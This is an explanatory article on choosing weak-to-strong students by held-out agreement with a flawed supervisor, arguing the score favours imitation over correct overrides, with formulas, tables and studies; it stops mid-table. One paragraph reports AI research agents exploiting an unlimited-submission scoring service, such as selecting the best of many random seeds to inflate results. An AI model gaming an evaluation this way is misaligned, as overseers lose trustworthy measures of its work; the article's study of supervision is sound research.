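# Choosing models by agreement with a weak supervisor, and the bias toward imitation

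## What does it mean to choose a model by its agreement with a weak supervisor?

Held-out agreement is a score for choosing among trained machine-learning models when nobody has the correct answers. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they usually try several settings as well. To decide which version to keep, they test each one on examples they left out of training. Those examples normally have correct labels, but in some projects the only labels come from a smaller model, a non-expert annotator or a hand-written rule, and some are wrong. Developers can still test each version against these flawed labels and keep the one that matches them most often.

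The weak supervisor is the flawed source of labels, and its answers are called weak labels. The student is the model that learns from those labels, and it is usually the more capable of the two. Ground truth means the correct labels, which an experimenter may have for measurement but does not use to select a model. Held-out agreement is the share of examples outside the student's training data on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. Much of its appeal is that it requires only labels the developer already has. But a student can score lower on it because it is right where the supervisor is wrong.

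### The weak-to-strong setup

The question in its present form comes from an experiment that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran at OpenAI and reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned that people will one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot check, such as a million lines of complicated code. No such models were available to study, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

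They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on ground truth, meaning they trained it further on one task. This model, the weak supervisor, then labeled a fresh set of examples. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground truth to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, a result they call the ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family. The tasks were 22 language datasets recast as yes/no questions, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. The student never trained on ground truth, yet it beat its supervisor in almost every setting. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because a large pretrained model already represents much of what the task requires, so the weak labels mainly serve to specify the task.

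They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a score against ground truth, usually accuracy, the share of examples a model gets right. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the GPT-2 supervisor was right 64.7% of the time on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. A student based on Qwen-14B reached 77.9% when fine-tuned on GPT-2's labels, and the same model reached 93.4% when fine-tuned on ground truth. The student gained 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, so its PGR was 0.46.

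PGR does not show the size of the gap, however. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, at 83.8%, the student rose to 88.1%. It gained only 4.3 points out of a possible 9.6, but PGR was almost unchanged at 0.45 because the possible gain had also shrunk. One point of accuracy changes PGR by about 0.035 with GPT-2 as the supervisor and by more than 0.10 with the better one. PGR can also fall below zero. On BoolQ, a set of reading questions, one of their students scored 62.2% under a supervisor that scored 64.9%, for a PGR of −0.11.

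### The selection procedure

A clean version of the experiment needs four separate datasets. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the work with openly available models, lists them as follows.

| Data split | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor training set | Ground truth | Train the weak supervisor |
| Student training set | Weak labels | Train the student |
| Held-out (validation) set | Weak labels | Choose which student to keep |
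| Test set | Ground truth | Measure the student that the rule chose |

The supervisor needs its own split of the data because a model tends to do better on examples it has trained on. If it labeled those examples for the student, its labels would be unusually accurate and wouldn't reflect the mistakes it ordinarily makes. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half, and had it label the other. They kept related examples together, so two candidate answers to the same question were always in the same half.

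To choose a stopping point, a developer would then:

1. Have the trained supervisor label the student training set and the held-out set.
2. Train the student on its training set and save a checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. Run every checkpoint on the held-out set and count how often its answer matches the supervisor's.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the highest count.

This is early stopping based on agreement with weak labels. An experimenter adds a fifth step, scoring the chosen checkpoint on the test set, but a developer without ground truth has to deploy the checkpoint from step 4 without that score.

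A developer can choose a configuration the same way. They train a separate student for each learning rate, training length or loss function (the quantity that training reduces), score all the students on the same held-out weak labels, and keep the one that agrees with those labels most. If each run also stopped early based on weak labels, the developer has used the same flawed labels both to decide when to stop each run and to choose among the runs.

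Agreement can be measured in several ways. The simplest is the match rate. Many supervisors output a probability instead of a yes or no, so the developer first hardens the labels by counting anything above 0.5 as a yes. The developer then does the same to the student's outputs and calculates the fraction that match.

Cross-entropy skips the hardening and compares the probabilities directly, with a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to outcomes the supervisor rates as likely. It can rank students differently from the match rate. Suppose the supervisor gives a 0.55 chance that an answer is correct, one student gives 0.95, and another gives 0.45. The first student counts as a match and the second does not. But the first has a cross-entropy of 1.38 and the second 0.71, where lower is better. The lowest possible value here, 0.69, goes to a student that outputs exactly 0.55.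 Cross-entropy therefore favors a student that matches the supervisor's confidence as well as its answers.

A third version is ROC AUC, the chance that the student scores a random example the supervisor labeled yes higher than a random example the supervisor labeled no. It measures only ranking, so the cut-off at 0.5 has no effect on it. A student that outputs 0.9 on every supervisor "yes" and 0.6 on every supervisor "no" has a perfect AUC of 1, although its match rate on a balanced set is only 50%.

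For tasks with numerical answers, agreement is measured by misfit, the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's. Lower misfit means higher agreement. Li and Cai (2026) note in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that misfit is already used to choose among students that learned from different supervisors.

### What held-out data catches and what it misses

Developers score models on held-out data because a large model can memorize its training set. After enough passes, it can reproduce every label, including the supervisor's random errors, without learning anything that carries over to new examples. Its agreement with the supervisor on the training set would rise as it memorized. Memorized labels don't help on held-out examples, so a model that has only memorized scores poorly there, and developers who choose by agreement won't select it.

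Held-out data does not offer the same protection against a student that has learned the supervisor's habits. For example, a supervisor that grades answers to science questions might tend to mark an answer correct whenever it contains a technical term. This habit affects both the training labels and the held-out labels, because the same supervisor produced them. A capable student can learn the habit from the training labels. If supervisor and student then both mark a wrong held-out answer correct because it contains a technical term, the score counts a match. EleutherAI's explanation of PGR also distinguishes this failure from overfitting to individual data points, and notes that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, gets a PGR of 0.

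There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Burns and colleagues trained their reward models for a single pass through the data, so a student had no repeated examples to memorize. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against ground truth often rose at first and then fell well before the pass was over. They interpret the decline as overfitting to the supervisor's errors in general rather than to particular training examples. More data might not fix this, because they argue that a student that simply fits unlimited weak labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly. A larger held-out set has a similar limitation, since it gives a more precise estimate of agreement but no new information about which model is right when the two differ.

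Li and Cai prove that last point for students that are linear in their labels and for squared error. They construct two imaginary worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and students, but different ground truth. In one world the first student has an average squared error of 4.25 and the second has 8.25; in the other world the figures swap. Each student's misfit with its own supervisor is exactly 1 in both worlds, and anything else a developer could compute from unlabeled inputs and weak labels is also the same in both. Any procedure that judges without correct labels whether a student has improved on its supervisor will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

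This is a deliberately constructed worst case, so it doesn't show that agreement usually picks bad models. Real students have knowledge from pretraining, and real supervisors make particular kinds of mistakes, some much easier to copy than others. But the theorem does show that the weak labels alone can't guarantee a good choice. Anyone who trusts the agreement score is also assuming something about how the supervisor goes wrong, whether or not they realize it.

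### Who uses the criterion

Burns and colleagues chose some of their models this way. They fine-tuned their language-task models for up to two epochs and stopped early based on accuracy against weak labels on a held-out set. They used a similar rule for their linear probes, which are small classifiers fitted on a frozen model's internal activations, over runs of up to 200 epochs. They did not stop the chess models (five epochs) or the reward models (one epoch) early. So among the paper's headline results, only the language-task figures are affected by any bias the criterion introduces. They also tried stopping based on ground truth, which they call "cheating", and on language tasks this recovered more of the performance gap than stopping based on weak labels.

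The researchers did use ground truth to choose their methods, checking results against it many times during development, although they kept the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. This seems a reasonable way to do research, but it makes the experiments less informative about a developer who must also use weak labels to choose a training method.

EleutherAI's protocol used this criterion throughout. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the student was Llama 3 8B, about sixteen times larger. The team trained each student for up to three epochs, with early stopping based on its ROC AUC against the supervisor's predictions on the held-out set. They found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. They also compared several loss functions, and none was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy. In that comparison, they used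 weak labels to choose the stopping point and ground-truth test labels to evaluate each loss function.

The same rule appears in research on noisy labels, where the weak supervisor is typically an error-prone annotation process. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports three figures for each method: the best test accuracy at any epoch, the average test accuracy over the last few epochs, and the test accuracy at the epoch where accuracy on a noisy validation set peaks. According to the benchmark, most earlier studies in the field reported one of the first two. A developer could not have identified the best epoch without the test labels, and only the third figure measures the accuracy of a checkpoint selected using noisy labels.

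Other weak-to-strong papers avoid the choice by fixing the length of training in advance. Lang and colleagues train every model for two epochs and otherwise use the default settings in OpenAI's published code. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tune their language models for one epoch at the default learning rates, with 28 small models as supervisors for a single Qwen-7B student. Fixing the length keeps the supervisor's mistakes from affecting the choice of checkpoint, but it is not obviously safer. If accuracy peaks halfway through an epoch, as it did for some of the OpenAI reward models, a fixed-length run continues past the peak.

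*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes selection on ground truth instead. A team of AI agents at Anthropic searched for better training methods. The agents had no labels of their own for the training or test data, but they could send predictions to a remote service as often as they liked and get back a PGR computed from ground truth. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning. Some of what the agents did simply exploited the service. In one extreme case, an agent trained models from many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, and they recommend testing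 any method found this way on new datasets.

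## How does the score count a correct override of the supervisor?

A correct override is an example that the supervisor gets wrong and the student gets right. On a yes/no task, the student can only be right by giving the opposite answer, so held-out agreement counts the override as a miss. It counts a copied error, where the student repeats the supervisor's mistake, as a match. How much this distorts the choice of a model depends on how many mistakes each student corrects and how it does on the other examples.

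### The four cases

Every held-out example on a yes/no task falls into one of four cases, and three quantities determine how common each case is. Supervisor accuracy, a, is the share of examples the supervisor gets right. The retention rate, h, is the share of those examples that the student also gets right. The override rate, o, is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student corrects.

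| Case | Share of examples | Adds to accuracy | Adds to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | a·h | Yes | Yes |
| Only the supervisor right | a·(1−h) | No | No |
| Only the student right (correct override) | (1−a)·o | Yes | No |
| Both wrong (copied error) | (1−a)·(1−o) | No | Yes |

Adding up the "yes" rows gives:

accuracy = a·h + (1−a)·o

agreement = a·h + (1−a)·(1−o)

The first term is the same in both formulas. Agreement therefore measures accuracy on the examples the supervisor gets right, but on the rest it counts repeated mistakes instead of correct answers. Suppose a student repeats one of the supervisor's mistakes at one checkpoint and corrects it at the next. Its accuracy rises by one example and its agreement falls by one. To return to its old agreement score, it would have to answer correctly one more of the examples that the supervisor gets right.

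Subtracting the second formula from the first gives (1−a)·(2o−1). Agreement is therefore higher than accuracy when the student corrects fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes, and lower when it corrects more than half.

Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Is Not Superseded*, prove the same thing in terms of error rates:

measured error = true error + label error − 2 × shared errors

Chen and Le were testing whether models can decide when an AI assistant should delete an outdated fact from its memory. Their reference labels were majority votes among three language-model annotators, two of them from the same family as one of the models under test. A person had also labeled 27 of the harder cases. The model differed from the person on 10 of these and the majority vote differed from the person on 11, with 7 cases in common. Measured against the majority vote, the model made 7 errors, which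 were the 3 cases where only the model differed from the person and the 4 where only the vote did. If the person was right every time, the model really made 10 errors, and the score understated them because the model shared 7 of the vote's errors and corrected only 4. Chen and Le treat this result as exploratory, because it depends on one person's reading and they can't rule out that the person was wrong on the 7 shared cases.

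### Ranking two students

A score can be very inaccurate and still be useful for choosing a model if it ranks the candidates correctly. The four cases give an exact rule for when the ranking is correct. The rule comes from simple algebra, not from a published theorem.

Among the examples the supervisor gets right, let R be the number that student A gets right minus the number that student B gets right. Let V be the same difference among the examples the supervisor gets wrong. A's lead in accuracy is then R + V, and its lead in agreement is R − V. The product of the two leads is R² − V², which is positive when the leads have the same sign. So accuracy and agreement rank the students the same way exactly when |R| > |V|, meaning the students' numbers of correct answers differ more on the examples the supervisor gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. If |V| > |R|, agreement reverses the order.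 If |R| and |V| are equal and not zero, the students tie on one score and differ on the other.

A made-up example shows how this plays out. There are 1,000 held-out examples, and the supervisor gets 700 right and 300 wrong.

| Student | Right, out of the 700 | Right, out of the 300 | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 679 | 30 | 70.9% | 94.9% |
| Corrector | 660 | 200 | 86.0% | 76.0% |
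| Undertrained | 560 | 150 | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Perfect | 700 | 300 | 100% | 70.0% |

The imitator matches the supervisor on 949 answers, of which 679 are correct and 270 are copied errors. A developer who goes by agreement would keep it, even though it is 15.1 points less accurate than the corrector. If training on ground truth would produce the perfect student, the corrector has a PGR of 0.53 and the imitator has a PGR of 0.03. The reversal follows from the rule, because the imitator gets only 19 more answers right than the corrector where the supervisor is correct, while the corrector gets 170 more right where the supervisor is wrong.

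Agreement ranks the corrector above the undertrained student, which is the right order. The corrector leads by 100 on the supervisor's correct answers and by 50 on its mistakes, so it wins on both scores. This is the only one of the six pairs that agreement ranks correctly, and it places the perfect student last of the four. A different set of candidates would give a different tally. Early checkpoints might differ mostly in how much of the basic task they have learned, which would make R large. R is small once every candidate retains nearly all of the supervisor's correct answers. The imitator and the perfect student differ on only 21 of those 700 answers, so their override rates decide the ranking.

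By the same algebra, one student's lead over another is R + V in accuracy and R − V in agreement, so agreement misstates the gap by 2V. If both students correct the same number of the supervisor's mistakes, agreement gives the exact gap, however large that number is. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar pattern in simulations that compared two medical tests against an imperfect reference test. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other's did not.

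The formulas allow a student to copy every supervisor mistake while keeping every correct answer, but real students may not be able to. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study data in which examples with wrong weak labels have many similar examples with correct ones. A student that tends to treat similar inputs alike can't copy a mistake without also getting some of those similar examples wrong. It then matches the supervisor on the mistake but loses matches on the correctly labeled examples it gets wrong.

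They also describe a case where a student can copy its supervisor exactly. The supervisor is a rule that marks a document as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student whose only input is which words appear can put all its weight on those two words. It would then agree with the rule on every document the rule covers and repeat all its errors. A simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text improved on the rule, although its agreement was necessarily lower.

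### A ceiling for good students

The perfect student scores 70% because a student that is always right disagrees with the supervisor exactly when the supervisor is wrong, so its agreement equals the supervisor's accuracy. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, illustrate this with eight images from a web search for chihuahuas. All eight are labeled "chihuahua", but four show muffins. A classifier that tells the dogs from the muffins perfectly matches only four labels, so it scores 50%.

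Medical researchers face this ceiling when they evaluate a new test against an older, fallible one. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, then made 5% of the reference diagnoses wrong at random. These errors alone lowered the new test's measured sensitivity (the share of positive cases it detects) from 97.0% to 92.9% and its measured specificity (the share of negative cases it clears) from 85.0% to 79.4%. They warn that a slightly unreliable reference could make it nearly impossible for even a perfect test to meet a requirement of 99% sensitivity. Omurtag and Fenton (2012) point out in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* that the problem is especially bad when the new test is supposed to be much better than the reference, which is also the situation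 in weak-to-strong training.

The ceiling can change the ranking because it doesn't apply equally to every candidate. An imitator can score well above the perfect student, up to 100%. McHugh and colleagues mention the medical counterpart, in which a test looks better than it is because it misclassifies the same patients as the reference, though they consider this rare.

Agreement also has a ceiling for imperfect students. To beat its supervisor by 10 points, a student has to disagree with it on at least 10% of examples, so its agreement can't exceed 90%. The disagreement rate also limits how far a student's accuracy can be from its supervisor's. The imitator disagrees with its supervisor on 5.1% of examples, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 64.9%, if every disagreement were a new mistake, to 75.1%, if every one were a correct override. The corrector disagrees on 24%, so its accuracy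 could be anywhere from 46% to 94%. Very high agreement is therefore good evidence that a student is about as accurate as its supervisor. A developer who always keeps the student with the highest agreement is keeping the one with the smallest possible improvement over the supervisor.

Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy also proves that the student copied some errors. In the example, at most 700 matches can come from the supervisor's correct answers, so the imitator's 949 matches must include at least 249 copied errors. The actual number is 270, because the imitator got 21 of those 700 questions wrong. Burns and colleagues used this reasoning in their OpenAI experiments. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so they concluded that their students were imitating some of its errors. To run the same check, a developer would need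 an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy, which generally requires at least a few correct labels.

Agreement below the supervisor's accuracy does not show that a student avoided copying or that it is accurate. Suppose one student retains 665 of the supervisor's 700 correct answers and overrides 285 of its 300 mistakes. Its accuracy is 95.0% and its agreement is 68.0%. A second student, which retains 530 correct answers and overrides 150 mistakes, has the same agreement but an accuracy of only 68.0%.

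Experimenters who have ground truth can separate these possibilities by measuring agreement separately on the examples the supervisor got right and the examples it got wrong. On yes/no tasks, the first figure is h and the second is 1−o. Burns and colleagues made both measurements for a training method that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. The method lowered agreement mostly on examples the supervisor got wrong, where a drop is desirable. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. By the subtraction formula, those students must have corrected more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

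They also found that larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though larger models have more capacity to fit the weak labels. On the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the performance gap while agreeing less with the supervisor. A developer who chose the student's size by agreement could therefore pick one that was too small.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained another copy of each strong model on ground truth, then split the test data more finely, by whether that copy and the weak supervisor were right. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, where the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time on average. The strong model can demonstrably correct these mistakes, and on a yes/no task the student would agree with the supervisor on only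 28.1% of them. Where the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. So students do learn some useful things from their supervisors, and this raises their agreement scores, as it should.

### Tasks with more than two possible answers

When there are more than two possible answers, a student can be wrong in a different way from its supervisor. In a chess puzzle, for example, the two might suggest different bad moves. The supervisor's mistakes then fall into three groups: the ones the student corrects, the ones it copies, and the ones where it gives a different wrong answer. If c is the share it copies, the formulas become:

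accuracy = a·h + (1−a)·o

agreement = a·h + (1−a)·c

With two classes, c is always 1−o. With more, the two can add up to less than 1 because the student can give a different wrong answer from the supervisor's, and correcting such an answer doesn't lower agreement. Suppose the earlier supervisor, with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, has a student that retains 560 of the right answers, overrides 60 of the wrong ones, copies 90 and gives a different wrong answer on 150. The student's accuracy is 62% and its agreement is 65%. If it then learns the correct answer to all 150, its accuracy rises to 77%, but agreement stays at 65% because it still disagrees with the supervisor on those examples. A developer looking only at agreement wouldn't see the improvement. If the student had instead learned to copy the supervisor on those 150, agreement would have risen to 80% with no gain in accuracy.

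This extra category makes it easier for agreement to understate accuracy. That only requires o to be larger than c, which a student could manage while correcting far fewer than half of the mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses this to show that a model can be better than its human annotators even when nobody has the true labels. It assumes that where the annotator is wrong, the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one, including the one the annotator chose. This makes o larger than c, so agreement is a lower bound on accuracy.

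The bound is useful for certifying one model but less useful for choosing between two, because the better model can easily have the lower bound. The assumption also fails for the students a developer should worry about, such as the imitator, which corrects 10% of the supervisor's mistakes and copies the other 90%. Its agreement is 24 points higher than its accuracy.

Some similarity measures count two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues criticize one of these, error consistency, because it gives a perfect score to two models that are always wrong in different ways. Held-out agreement doesn't have this problem, because it compares the answers themselves.

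### Scores that use probabilities

The match rate charges the same price for every override on a yes/no task. Cross-entropy charges more when either model is confident. Suppose the supervisor gives probability q to a wrong answer and the student gives probability p to the correct one. The student's score on that example, where lower is better, is:

cross-entropy = −(1−q)·ln p − q·ln(1−p)

| Student's probability for the correct answer | Supervisor 55% sure of the wrong answer | Supervisor 95% sure of the wrong answer |
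|---|---|---|
| Same as the supervisor's | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 1.67 | 2.85 |
| 99% | 2.54 | 4.38 |

An override adds almost no penalty when both the student and the supervisor are hesitant. A 99% confident override of a 95% confident supervisor adds 4.18 to the penalty, compared with copying the supervisor, and this amount grows without limit as the student approaches certainty. A student that assigns 90% where the supervisor assigns 95% adds only about 0.017, so it would take about 250 such differences to equal that one override. A few confident corrections could therefore badly hurt the score of a student that is otherwise very close to its supervisor.

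Cross-entropy rewards a student for matching the supervisor's confidence as well as its answers, even when the supervisor is wrong. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) write cross-entropy as the sum of two parts. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. The other is the supervisor's uncertainty, which is the same for every student, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

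Held-out cross-entropy also penalizes a student for being more confident in a correct answer than its supervisor was. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) find theoretically that more confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors. If so, the score penalizes a trait that tends to go with improvement. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using the match rate to decide when to stop training, although they trained their language-task students on the supervisor's probabilities.

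Both of these theory papers also look at reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the student and the supervisor in the formula. They propose it for training students, but the arithmetic is the same if a developer uses it to choose one. It limits the penalty for a confident override to 0.80 when the supervisor is 55% sure of the wrong answer, and to 3.00 when it is 95% sure. Copying is still rewarded, because the lowest (best) score goes to a student that is completely certain of whichever answer the supervisor prefers.

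Goel and colleagues' similarity score includes a less strict measure, the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its probabilities. If the supervisor gives 55% to a wrong answer and 45% to the correct one, a student that is certain of the wrong answer scores 0.55 and a student that is certain of the correct one scores 0.45. The override lowers the score by only 0.10. If the supervisor gives 95% to the wrong answer, the override lowers the score by 0.90, close to the full point lost under the match rate. This measure would help most with a supervisor that tends to be unsure when it is wrong. If the supervisor is just as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers, an override lowers the score as much as agreeing with a correct answer raises it, and the imitator keeps its advantage.

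## When does agreement with flawed labels still pick the most accurate model?

Held-out agreement ranks models correctly when the supervisor's mistakes are random. Suppose an annotator answers yes/no questions and presses the wrong key on 30% of them, for reasons that have nothing to do with the questions. A student can't learn which answers will be wrong, because nothing in a question gives it away. It is therefore as likely to be right where the annotator slipped as anywhere else, and its retention rate and override rate both equal its overall accuracy, s. Putting s in place of both rates in the agreement formula gives:

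agreement = a·s + (1−a)·(1−s) = (1−a) + (2a−1)·s

As long as the supervisor's accuracy, a, is above 0.5, expected agreement rises linearly with the student's accuracy, so the more accurate of two students also has the higher expected agreement. With a = 0.7, a student that is right 80% of the time should agree with the supervisor 62% of the time, one that is right 90% of the time should agree 66% of the time, and a perfect one 70%. If a is exactly 0.5, expected agreement is 50% for every student, and if a is below 0.5, the more accurate student has the lower expected agreement.

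The earlier comparison of R and V gives the same result. If student A is 10 points more accurate than student B on 1,000 examples, independence means A gets about 70 more right among the supervisor's 700 correct answers and about 30 more right among its 300 mistakes. A therefore gains about 70 matches with the supervisor and loses about 30, which leaves it with about 40 more matches than B.

Under this formula, no student can agree with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues often saw higher agreement, which is a sign that the students' errors were not independent of the supervisor's.

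### The cost in extra labels

Random errors preserve the order of the students but shrink the differences between them. With a = 0.7, a 2-point lead in accuracy becomes a 0.8-point lead in agreement. The errors barely change how much that gap varies by chance from one held-out set to another. When two students give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them matches the label, whether the label is right or wrong, so the variation depends almost entirely on how often the students differ. Because the gap is 0.4 times as large and the variation is about the same, a developer needs about 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels to detect it.

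For example, suppose one student is right 80% of the time, another is right 78% of the time, and they give different answers to 10% of the questions. For the expected gap to be twice its standard error, a developer needs about 1,000 correct labels or about 6,250 weak ones. The cost rises steeply as the supervisor gets worse:

| Supervisor accuracy | Share of the accuracy gap that remains | Labels needed, compared with ground truth |
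|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 times |

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced some of the labels on images of handwritten digits with random wrong digits, trained a small neural network on them, and kept the epoch that best matched a held-out set of noisy labels. When 80% of the labels were wrong, the chosen epoch was less accurate than the best one by 3.8 points with 500 held-out labels, 2.0 points with 1,000 and 0.8 points with 5,000. At 60% noise, the gap was at most 0.5 points for any of these sizes. The method can still work at 80% noise because the wrong labels are spread over nine digits, so the correct digit appears 20% of the time, compared with about 9% for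 each wrong one.

A bigger held-out set usually leaves less data for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, measured the effect on accuracy using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% random label errors. The selected model reached 80.3% accuracy with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30% held out. They propose stopping training when the number of training-set predictions that change from one epoch to the next reaches its first low point. This rule needs no held-out labels, so the model could train on all the data, and accuracy rose to 81.6%.

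*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) describes another method, which trains two copies of each candidate on separate halves of the data and keeps the candidate whose copies disagree least. Random label errors differ between the halves, so copies of a candidate that fits them will disagree. On 15 real datasets with label noise, the accuracy gap between the chosen candidate and the best one was 60% smaller with this method than with a held-out set. But if the same supervisor labeled both halves, both copies could learn the same systematic errors and agree perfectly.

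In weak-to-strong training, a shortage of labels is often easy to fix because the supervisor is a model and can label as many new inputs as the developer can collect. If the supervisor's errors are random, agreement with its labels eventually ranks the models correctly as the number of labels grows. But extra labels don't change the size of the imitation bias.

### Mistakes that depend on the correct answer

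Annotators usually make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Someone sorting animal photographs, for example, may mislabel wolves as dogs much more often than dogs as wolves. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that noisy validation labels can still be useful when errors are uneven in this way. Researchers had already been using such labels to tune models, but without a theoretical justification.

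The proof needs two assumptions. One is class-conditional noise, which means that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the correct label. Wolves may be easier to mislabel than dogs, but every wolf must have the same chance of getting the label "dog", whether or not it looks like a dog. The other is diagonal dominance, which means that within each class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong label. If 40% of wolves have the label "wolf", 30% "dog" and 30% "fox", the condition holds for wolves even though most of their labels are wrong.

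Under these assumptions, a perfect classifier has the highest possible expected agreement with the labels, provided the set of possible classifiers includes one (Theorem 1). Its agreement equals the share of labels that are correct. As another classifier's expected agreement approaches this maximum, its accuracy approaches 100%.

To see why, suppose 70% of wolves are labeled "wolf", 20% "dog" and 10% "fox". For any given wolf, a classifier has a 70% chance of matching the label if it answers "wolf", 20% if it answers "dog" and 10% if it answers "fox". It can't tell which wolves are mislabeled, because nothing in the photographs distinguishes them, so it matches the most labels by answering "wolf" for every wolf. The same reasoning applies to every class.

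Chen and colleagues also limit how inaccurate a classifier can be if its agreement is near the maximum:

error rate ≤ (maximum agreement − agreement) / smallest gap

The smallest gap is the smallest difference, across all classes, between the chance of the correct label and the chance of a particular wrong one. For wolves, the gap is 70 − 20 = 50 points. If no class has a smaller gap, a classifier whose agreement is 5 points below the maximum is wrong on at most 10% of examples.

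However, this theorem doesn't guarantee that agreement will rank two imperfect students correctly. Suppose half the correct answers are "no" and half are "yes", and the supervisor labels 70% of the "no" examples and 80% of the "yes" examples correctly. A perfect student would agree with 75% of the labels. Each error on a "no" example lowers the expected number of matches by 0.4, because the chance of a match falls from 70% to 30%. Each error on a "yes" example lowers it by 0.6.

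| Student | Errors, as a share of all examples | Accuracy | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5%, all where the answer is "no" | 90.5% | 71.2% |
| B | 7.0%, all where the answer is "yes" | 93.0% | 70.8% |

A scores higher on agreement, even though B is 2.5 points more accurate. More held-out labels wouldn't change this, because these are expected scores, not estimates from a small sample.

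Theorem 3 bounds the sampling error. With n noisy labels, a given classifier's measured agreement exceeds its expected agreement by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1−δ. For 1,000 labels and a probability of 99%, the bound is 4.8 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues describe this bound as very tight, but with random errors and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, 4.8 points of agreement corresponds to 12 points of accuracy. The theorem also covers only one model, which the developer must pick before looking at the scores. Extending the bound to a comparison of 20 checkpoints in the standard way raises it to about 6.2 points. The bound is a worst-case limit, and typical errors would be smaller.

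Selecting checkpoints by their agreement with noisy labels worked well in experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy ended at 74.2% accuracy, while the checkpoint that best matched 5,000 noisy labels reached 90.1%. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images with naturally occurring label errors, selection with 14,000 noisy labels gave 69.1% accuracy, and selection with 14,000 clean labels gave 69.0%.

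### Which kinds of noise guarantee the right choice?

Developers usually have a handful of imperfect candidates, so a theorem about the perfect classifier is of limited help. Toner and Storkey therefore asked when the candidate with the fewest errors against noisy labels is also the one with the fewest true errors. They describe noise using three properties:

- **Uniform:** The chance of each mislabeling is the same for every input with the same correct label, which is what Chen and colleagues call class-conditional noise.
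- **Symmetric:** Every wrong label is equally likely.
- **Class-preserving:** At every input, the most likely noisy label is the same as the most likely correct label. If a photograph of a wolf is more likely to get the label "dog" than "wolf", the noise is not class-preserving.

If the noise is uniform and symmetric, the two error rates have a linear relationship:

noisy error = true error × (1 − cη/(c−1)) + η

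Here c is the number of classes and η is the share of labels the noise makes wrong. With two classes, the multiplier is 1−2η, which equals 2a−1, so the line is the same as before. Symmetric noise is class-preserving if η is below 50% for two classes or below 90% for ten. When Toner and Storkey trained a network on handwritten digits with 36% symmetric noise, its noisy and true accuracy at each epoch lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

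They summarize their theory in five facts.

| Fact | Kind of noise | What follows |
|---|---|---|
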